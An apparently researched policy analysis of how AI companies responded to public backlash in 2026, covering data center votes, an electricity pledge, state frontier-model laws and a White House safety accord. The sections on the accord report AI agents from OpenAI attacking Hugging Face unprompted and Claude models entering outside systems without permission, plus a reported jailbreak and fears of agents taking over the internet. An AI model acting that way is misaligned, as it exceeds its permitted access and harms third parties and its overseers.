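The 41 contests took place where opposition was likely to be strong, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a project is planned nearby or people have organized against one. The results therefore can't be read as a national referendum. Ohio alone had 21 of the contests. But *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so hostility there extends beyond the towns that voted.

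### What each company has offered

Companies began making larger offers to local communities before the election. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) describes Amazon's program as a reaction to growing opposition.

| Company | Money for communities | Taxes and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $1 billion over five years | Has stopped asking officials for non-disclosure agreements and will publish more about energy and water use |
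| Google | Local programs to reach $1 billion by the end of 2027 | Will pay full property tax on new sites and has stopped asking officials for non-disclosure agreements |
| Meta | $1 billion in the coming years | Is reviewing its use of non-disclosure agreements |
| Microsoft | Has a "Datacenter Community Pledge" | Will forgo a few local tax breaks and has stopped asking officials for non-disclosure agreements |
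| OpenAI | Tens of millions of dollars for school lunches, parks, first responders and other causes | Published a policy blueprint that renames data centers "compute campuses" |

Amazon's money will go to community colleges, job training and more efficient home energy use, among other things, according to *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The big AI developers are paying for a separate $500 million effort to test wage insurance, which makes up part of a worker's lost pay, and other ways of coping with AI. That effort at least addresses the public's main worry about AI, though it is still far from providing wage insurance to workers in general.

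These sums are small compared with what the companies spend. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $600 billion this year on capital projects, mostly data centers. The three $1 billion promises total about 0.5% of that, and the companies will pay the money over several years. Google's promise to pay property tax is probably worth more to a town, but it doesn't affect the sales tax exemptions that nearly 40 states offer.

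Little of this money has arrived yet, because most of the larger programs date from this autumn. Teachers near a huge Meta data center in Louisiana have received bonuses of $50,000, which shows that a project can bring real benefits. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group opposing an Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, dismissed the company's commitments as "propaganda". A Minnesota environmental group that has sued over two prospective Google sites told Levy and Huamani that it had seen more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details.

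All these offers are parallel action, since each company chose its own terms. Competition for sites may improve the offers, because a town can compare Amazon's with Google's. But a company gains nothing by behaving well in a town that has banned every data center, so the companies also share an interest in making the whole industry more acceptable.

### The joint promise on electricity bills

Companies have cooperated most on electricity bills. In 2025 demand from data centers began to push up bills across a 13-state grid that stretches from Illinois to New Jersey. Companies first responded individually, including Microsoft with a five-point plan. President Trump then announced a common pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), seven companies signed it at the White House on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft,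 OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic was not among them; five days before the signing, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

1. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supplies to meet their new demand, and pay the full cost.
2. They will pay for all the grid upgrades that their data centers need.
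3. They will negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment reserved for them even if they don't use it.
4. They will hire local people and train them.
5. They will help to keep the grid reliable, for example by making backup generators available during shortages whenever possible.

The first commitment matters most, because a data center can pay for its own power and power lines and still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a region's customers use 100 units of electricity at $50 each, and a new data center needs ten more, which raises the price to $55. The data center pays $550 for its power, but the other customers now pay $5,500 instead of $5,000. To protect them, the company has to add enough new supply to bring the price back down to $50. A power plant can take years to build, so bills may rise long before it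 opens.

In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump declared that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs won't raise household electricity costs. Neither document sets a penalty, appoints an inspector or requires the companies to report their progress. A household whose bill went up would also struggle to show that a particular data center raised it. The third commitment is the most promising because a state regulator can write a negotiated rate into its rules, and a company that wants electricity then has to pay that rate.

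In July, Trump added utilities, governors and more developers to the pledge. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed by then. Broader membership could make the pledge more effective, since utilities and states decide how to divide the cost of the grid. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress was working that same week on a bill to turn similar protections into law.

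There is little sign so far that the pledge has lowered bills. The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to the Associated Press' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). In October, several Democratic senators reported that the big technology companies weren't covering the full cost of expanding the grid and were still seeking tax breaks. Their party was campaigning on the issue for an election a month later, but no independent figures show that the companies are keeping the pledge.

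The electricity pledge is probably the clearest case so far of public hostility producing a joint promise from AI companies. Bills rose, people complained, politicians of both parties took up the complaint, and fierce rivals signed the same text within months, without an accident or court case in between. The other candidate is the voluntary White House accord on AI safety, signed in September, but its causes are harder to separate.

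The conditions for this promise were unusually favorable, though. Trump convened the companies and wanted data centers built as fast as possible, so signing pleased him as well as the public. The promise costs the companies money but doesn't hold back any of their models. The companies need enormous amounts of power anyway, and paying for new plants helps them get it.

The pledge also failed to calm the public. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, even weak voluntary measures reduced support for strict rules, especially if the whole industry took part. Seven of the largest companies made this pledge together in March, yet voters approved bans in November. Opposition might have been even stronger without the pledge, but people can see from their monthly electricity bills whether it is working. They would have no such regular evidence about a promise to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

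### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centers. Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas in an upset. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after making data centers a central campaign theme and calling Husted "the face of data centers". Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts attacking Republicans for backing a 2025 measure that would have blocked state AI laws, and Democrats defeated sitting Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Brad Carson, who co-founded the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the result an "AI earthquake".

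But Democrats won almost everywhere, whether or not data centers were an issue. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained in any. If Democrats gained six points across a state, a six-point gain by a candidate who attacked data centers is not evidence that the attack helped. To show that the issue decided races, someone would have to find that these candidates did better than similar Democrats who talked about other things. A Daily Yonder analysis listed by McLaren found that the effect on the vote was mixed in rural counties with data centers.

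Polls don't settle the matter either, because they asked different questions and got very different answers. In one, 1% of voters said that AI or data centers had mattered to their vote, and in another, 56% did. Californians also appeared to have rejected a wealth tax on billionaires that the state's technology leaders had spent heavily to defeat, so voters' resentment of the industry was limited.

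The industry's political spending did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, tracked the $250 million spent by the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). By the morning after the election, the super PACs' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

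These totals combine two industries, so they don't show how Leading the Future, the network backed by Greg Brockman and Silicon Valley investors, did on its own. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that the largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also failed. Public First, a rival group that wants more regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

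That overstates it, because Republicans in close races were losing with or without help from AI companies, and many of the candidates who favored regulation were winning along with the rest of their party. The industry was also a fairly small donor. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI and cryptocurrency money together came to about 7% of that.

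Most of the races these committees entered were in safe seats, where the candidates they backed were sure to win. The spending can still buy goodwill with a future legislator and warn others that opposing the industry may hurt them politically. Any effect will show up in votes on bills over the next two years.

Supporters of regulation had money from the industry as well. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political organization, putting the company on the opposite side from OpenAI's president, Brockman. A few candidates known for their interest in AI safety won or were leading after election night, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota. They may have more influence than a group this small usually would, because few members of Congress know the subject well and colleagues often follow those who do.

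### Three state laws on frontier models

Three states passed laws on the most capable AI models while most voters were thinking about electricity bills. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, compares the laws.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
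| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar reporting duty |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

All three are legal duties, the highest of the five degrees of coordination. But in California and New York, developers must publish and follow a safety framework whose contents they still decide, so they can choose to write a modest one.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Polls found that most Californians supported the bill, though its supporters had paid for some of those polls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure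 and which Anthropic had already endorsed.

In New York, the companies won changes to the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can easily afford that fine.

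Public opinion probably helped these bills pass, but it had little visible effect on their contents. Both governors received a popular, strict bill, and both ended up with a weaker one that at least some developers could accept. No AI catastrophe forced them to act either. Deaths linked to chatbots influenced California's separate law on companion chatbots much more directly.

Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed had also included audits. A weak first law therefore didn't prevent a stronger one, and may have helped by giving Illinois a text to build on and showing that developers could operate under regulation. AI had also become a more prominent issue by 2026, and it is hard to say how much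 each factor contributed.

The federal government acted faster on security fears than on public anger. In June 2026 Amazon reported a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from offering its strongest models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Platformer. Voters had almost nothing to do with this small piece of coordination between rivals.

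### The push to override state laws

Much of the industry would like Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. A national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject is called federal preemption. Supporters argue that developers sell the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules, and that differing rules are hardest on small companies. This argument would be stronger if Congress had a strict national law ready, because without one, preemption would remove the three existing sets of state rules and put nothing in their place.

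The first serious attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025. The House passed a budget bill in May that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Child-safety groups, musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations, and Republican governors who wanted to keep their powers had all objected. Few of them were thinking mainly about frontier models.

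In December 2025 Trump tried another route by issuing an executive order. The order couldn't cancel state laws, so he used it to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress, but told them not to override state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure, two of the subjects that make voters angriest. He made no such exception for laws on frontier models, which fewer voters have heard of.

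The midterms have made preemption harder. Opponents have now used the 2025 vote against House Republicans, and some Republicans are turning against the industry for their own reasons. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri endorsed a nationwide moratorium on data centers a week after the election. According to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026), the industry also expects Democrats to call its executives before committees and to try to undo Republican efforts to block state laws. But Trump can veto whatever they pass. If preemption happens in the next two years, it will probably be part of a trade in which Democrats accept a single national standard and the companies accept stricter duties than they have now.

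### When companies bargain and when they fight

AI companies bargain most readily with people who can block something they badly want to do. Suppose a finished data center would earn $1 billion a year. If a town could delay it for a year, the company would gladly give the town's schools $50 million to avoid the wait. A legislator who proposes safety tests has no similar leverage until the bill is close to passing, so the company can put off bargaining and spend its money on defeating the bill.

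The companies would also rather spend money than accept delays or give up control. A developer that pays for power lines can still train whatever it likes. The companies fought hard to remove the original RAISE Act's ban on releasing certain models, which would have let a state official interfere with their main product.

When some kind of law looks inevitable, companies may support a mild version. Uniform disclosure rules are a small burden for a large developer, especially one that already publishes a safety framework, and they require its rivals to disclose too. This would have been a sensible reason for Anthropic to endorse SB 53. It also fits what Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, complained of in the *Newsweek* webinar. He said the industry is in effect asking for rules that "don't really do too much".

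The industry often bargains with its opponents while fighting them. While the big technology companies were offering towns more money and openness, their trade association, the Data Center Coalition, spent more than $10 million on advertisements promoting data centers in ten states. OpenAI published its plan for friendlier "compute campuses" in the same week that candidates backed by its president's political network lost.

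Opponents of data centers could in theory ask for more than lower bills. A state that controls a large share of future computing capacity, as Texas does, could demand that developers accept outside safety testing before it lifts a moratorium. A town council probably couldn't, because its authority is usually limited to land use and it has no way to judge a test of an AI model. So far the demands have been about local concerns. The 27 measures that voters approved in November covered only where and how companies may build, not what they may run inside.

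## Did public backlash bring about the 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord?

Opponents of data centers have fought mostly over land, noise and electricity bills, but in September 2026 the dispute turned to the models themselves. The heads of several rival developers said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, and on 29 September six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Public pressure may have contributed, since AI was unpopular and the midterm elections were five weeks away. But AI agents had also been breaking into other companies' computers, which would have worried the developers regardless of public opinion.

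### From a hacking incident to a White House lunch

The federal government was interested in frontier models before the calls to slow down and the White House accord. Trump issued an order on the models at the start of June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

Over the summer, several developers disclosed accidents. In the worst, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed an accident and that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission.

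In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger AI poses to humanity. Employees of AI companies published an open letter around the same time. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already privately discussing an industry-wide standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

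Amodei's rivals agreed with him within days, at least in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and other industry leaders had said by 16 September that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei had proposed letting outside evaluators work inside each company. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, without waiting for a new law.

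Trump disagreed, and on the morning of 29 September he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He then had lunch with the executives at the White House and signed the accord with six of them, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before Altman presented other new products on the 29th. During his presentation, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents started breaking into other computers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

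### What Amodei asked for

Amodei had not always wanted to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

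Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

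His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
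2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

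The evaluators matter for the rest of the plan too, because a developer has little reason to slow down if its rivals can secretly carry on. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any commitment about pace.

He wants to slow down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", without asking anyone to stop training models. He thinks the United States would then lose little of its strategic advantage. He compares the slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

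### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the electricity pledge in March. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

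Under the accord, each company that trains and releases frontier models should do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering "technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the job of making sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
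3. Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The only mention of legislation is a remark that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law eventually. Each company's own board is responsible for oversight, and the four steps give the government no role in it.

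| | Amodei's plan | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of employees | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Pace of development | Common limits on unchecked progress | No limits |
| Role of government | Requires every frontier developer to admit evaluators and helps them coordinate | May turn the four steps into law later |
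| Other countries | Agreements among democracies, then with authoritarian governments | None |

The accord is mostly a joint promise, with a small element of a checked promise. An outsider will review each company's controls, but the company chooses the reviewer, and the findings go to the company's own board. None of the accord's four steps requires the company to publish them.

Keeping the promises may not require much of the companies either. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had previously promised to. Illinois's new law will require audits from 2028, so in promising audits the signatories mostly agreed to start early.

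### Why the executives called for a slowdown

The cause of the September statements should be something that changed shortly before September, and it should show in what the executives said and did. The accidents meet both conditions. They were recent, Amodei gives one as a reason, and OpenAI gave up more by holding back a model than it would have by posting on social media. The faster pace of AI research also fits, though outsiders depend largely on the companies for evidence of it.

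Public dislike of AI fits the timing much less well. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, and developers had raced ahead throughout those years. People ranked the subject higher in September than in August, but the accidents and the executives' warnings may have caused part of that rise. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, after the executives had spoken. In that poll, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

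Amodei's essay seems unlikely to be an attempt to make AI more popular. An executive who mainly wanted people to feel better about the technology would hardly tell them that it might take over the internet within a year. He does say that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but he presents this as a benefit of his plan, not as his reason for it. Executives don't always give their real reasons, though, and worry about their own agents is less embarrassing to admit than public dislike of their industry.

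The private talks on a standards body are weaker evidence against the influence of public opinion than they may seem. Because the talks came before the essay, neither the essay nor anything later, including the late-September polls and the White House meeting, can have started the companies' cooperation. But earlier public distrust could still have contributed. Americans had been wary of AI for years by then, and a standards body is a sensible response to a bad reputation as well as to a dangerous product, as chemical companies showed with Responsible Care.

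If staff pressure caused the executives to act, they should have acted soon after staff protested, and the company with the unhappiest staff should have acted first. Both happened, since ABC News places the executives' agreement after Coxon's resignation, and Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, took the lead. Anthropic also had good reason to worry about its staff because so many of them came from the AI safety community. But Amodei doesn't list the resignation among his reasons, and it was a less obvious problem for Altman and Musk, since Coxon didn't work for either of them. Staff pressure probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their views.

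Planned stock listings could have given the executives reasons both for and against calling for a slowdown. A company about to sell shares might promise to be careful so that investors worry less about accidents and new laws, but it would also want to avoid telling them that its main product should improve more slowly. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and, in a prospectus that leaked just before the accord, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning was hardly meant to reassure investors, but it doesn't prove the company was sincere, because companies include alarming warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

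OpenAI did the opposite and put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It would also have been a bad month to go public. Google, Meta and Nvidia were already listed, so plans to go public don't explain why they signed the accord.

Amodei's critics prefer a commercial explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and wanted the government to require everyone to do the kind of testing it already did. Karpf adds that Amodei would have delayed going public if he had been worried enough.

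Altman and Musk responded favorably to the plan, though competitors would be expected to object if it were mainly a way to hold them back. They may have thought that the leader had more to lose from a slowdown than they did, or that agreeing carried no risk because the slowdown wouldn't happen. Anthropic's commercial interest probably helps explain which rules Amodei proposed, but not why he proposed a slowdown in September, because Anthropic had been asking for regulation since at least 2023.

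Public backlash was at most a minor cause of the calls to slow down. The executives had seen something alarming in their own systems, and at least one of their employees had resigned and said so in public.

### Why Trump wanted an accord

Public opinion had much more to do with the accord than with the calls to slow down, because Trump's party had an election to fight. If the election mattered, one would expect a public event before 3 November that addressed what voters were angry about. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, announced the accord together. Trump then answered reporters' questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the executives lined up behind him. When someone asked whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in November, he said the companies would make communities "happy". He also said they had agreed to give more money to local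 schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology". This is the reporters' wording, not the White House's, so it is only moderate evidence of what the organizers wanted. But the accord itself contains a similar idea. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg stressed public confidence at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

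On the day of the accord, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress and had to be able to make convincing claims about safety, "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". The remark shows that he had the public in mind, but it is limited evidence that backlash led to the accord. He was explaining OpenAI's own decisions about which models to train, and Brockman signed the accord for the company. Technology companies also talk about trust very often, and doing so requires nothing of them.

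The terms show much less influence from voters. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but the accord doesn't limit its speed, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord also contains nothing about jobs, children or electricity bills, the public's strongest complaints. Trump's promises about schools and energy costs were separate from the four steps.

The accidents, on the other hand, clearly influenced the accord's text. The signatories promised to keep their models from hacking other systems, soon after three of them had disclosed that their models had done something similar. Without the accidents, they would have had little reason to single out this danger alongside the much older worries about biological and chemical weapons. But the companies had disclosed several of the accidents by August, so the accidents don't explain why the signing took place on 29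 September. Amodei's essay and the approaching election both explain the date better.

Another possible reason to sign was to avoid regulation, but no federal bill had an obvious chance of passing, and Trump could veto anything he disliked. The threat from the states was more serious, with new laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in January. The prospect of a Democratic Congress may also have made the companies more cooperative.

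The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord looks like pre-emptive self-regulation, and all six companies present took part. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, full participation reduced support for strict rules the most. There is little sign that the accord reduced public support for regulation. In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% of Americans still wanted more regulation of AI.

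Political donations may partly explain why the terms were so mild. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But Anthropic, which had paid for a campaign in favor of regulation and was in open conflict with the administration, signed the same document as everyone else. That suggests donations did not decide the matter, since Trump's supporters got no better terms than his opponents. Trump also had his own reasons for keeping the terms light, since he saw AI as a race with China that would have no "second place".

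The electricity pledge of March 2026 is a useful comparison. AI was unpopular then too, Trump was also the convenor, and most of the same companies signed, but their promise was to pay for power. They made a joint promise about the safety of their models only after the summer's accidents. This suggests that unpopularity alone was enough to produce a pledge on electricity costs but not one on model safety. The comparison isn't perfect, because several AI companies had made voluntary safety promises at President Biden's White House in 2023 without any accident of this kind.

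Most likely, the accidents and the speed of AI research made the companies willing to agree on something, and the election made Trump want to be seen agreeing with them. There would probably have been no accord on frontier models that month without the accidents. The companies might still have set up a standards body if there had been no backlash, but Trump would have had much less reason to gather them in front of the cameras. The public had some influence over when and how the accord came about and very little over its terms, as one would expect when many people dislike AI but few base their vote on it.

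### Is the accord worth having?

The accord's supporters see it as a reasonable compromise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, and pointed out that they also innovate in safety. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei was more cautious, calling the accord "a start" and saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

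A better argument for the accord is that it sets the same minimum standard for very different companies. Even xAI, which did badly in the Future of Life Institute's index, has now promised to bring in an outside auditor, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. If one careless developer can ruin the whole industry's reputation, improving the weakest company is worth more than further refining the strongest. The board committees could also help, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

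*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and predicts that the companies will be "policing each other", because an accident could put them all at risk. Nuclear operators had the same incentive, but they also had INPO's inspectors and a federal regulator that could close a plant. None of the accord's four steps lets one company inspect another, and the companies can't punish a member that breaks its word.

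Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and noted that accidents will have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord lacks these measures, but that is a weak reason not to sign it unless signing makes them less likely.

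The independence of the auditors is a more specific problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's provision on independent assessments a giant loophole. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and it would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work. Karpf, who doesn't have that conflict of interest, raised a similar objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it.

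Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI industry's backers pay them well, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. But if they earn a fifth of what the engineers working beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the same company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

This objection applies at least as much to the accord. Amodei's evaluators would see the company's daily work, whereas an auditor under the accord could in principle spend a few weeks checking documents. Poorly paid evaluators could still notice a serious problem and report it. It is less clear what would happen next, because a company that let the evaluators in voluntarily could also remove them.

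### What has happened since

Trump said on the day of the signing that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he wants the government to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor as vice chairs. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that the force's task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

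Congress has given the force no legal powers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't order companies to do anything on its own. The force also has a purpose besides safety. Trump said it would ensure that the United States continues "to lead the world" in AI, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). The force will eventually have to choose between these aims, for example if an auditor finds a serious fault in the country's best model.

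The government's technical experts have also moved closer to the White House. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the Commerce Department that works on AI safety. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that, after a recent request, its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This could give Clayton's group better technical advice, but also make it harder for the center to publish a finding that embarrasses the president.

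There has been less progress on the international part of Amodei's plan. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). "We're leading," he told reporters. "Why would I want to do anything?" In the Paris Declaration of 10 November, a group of governments acknowledged that no state or company can manage the risks of frontier models alone, and described protecting citizens and businesses as a collective responsibility (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

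The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire their outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

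Officials could have let the accord drop after the 3 November election, but they made it more specific a month later, which suggests it was not only an election gesture. Security was again on the agenda. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

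## Do AI companies keep the promises they make together?

The White House accord was at least the third broad safety promise that rival AI companies had made to a government. Two earlier promises, from 2023 and 2024, are old enough to assess. Companies kept them unevenly, and those that fell short faced no penalty.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign. The companies made eight commitments:

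1. Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, which is called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish what their models can and can't do.
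7. Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

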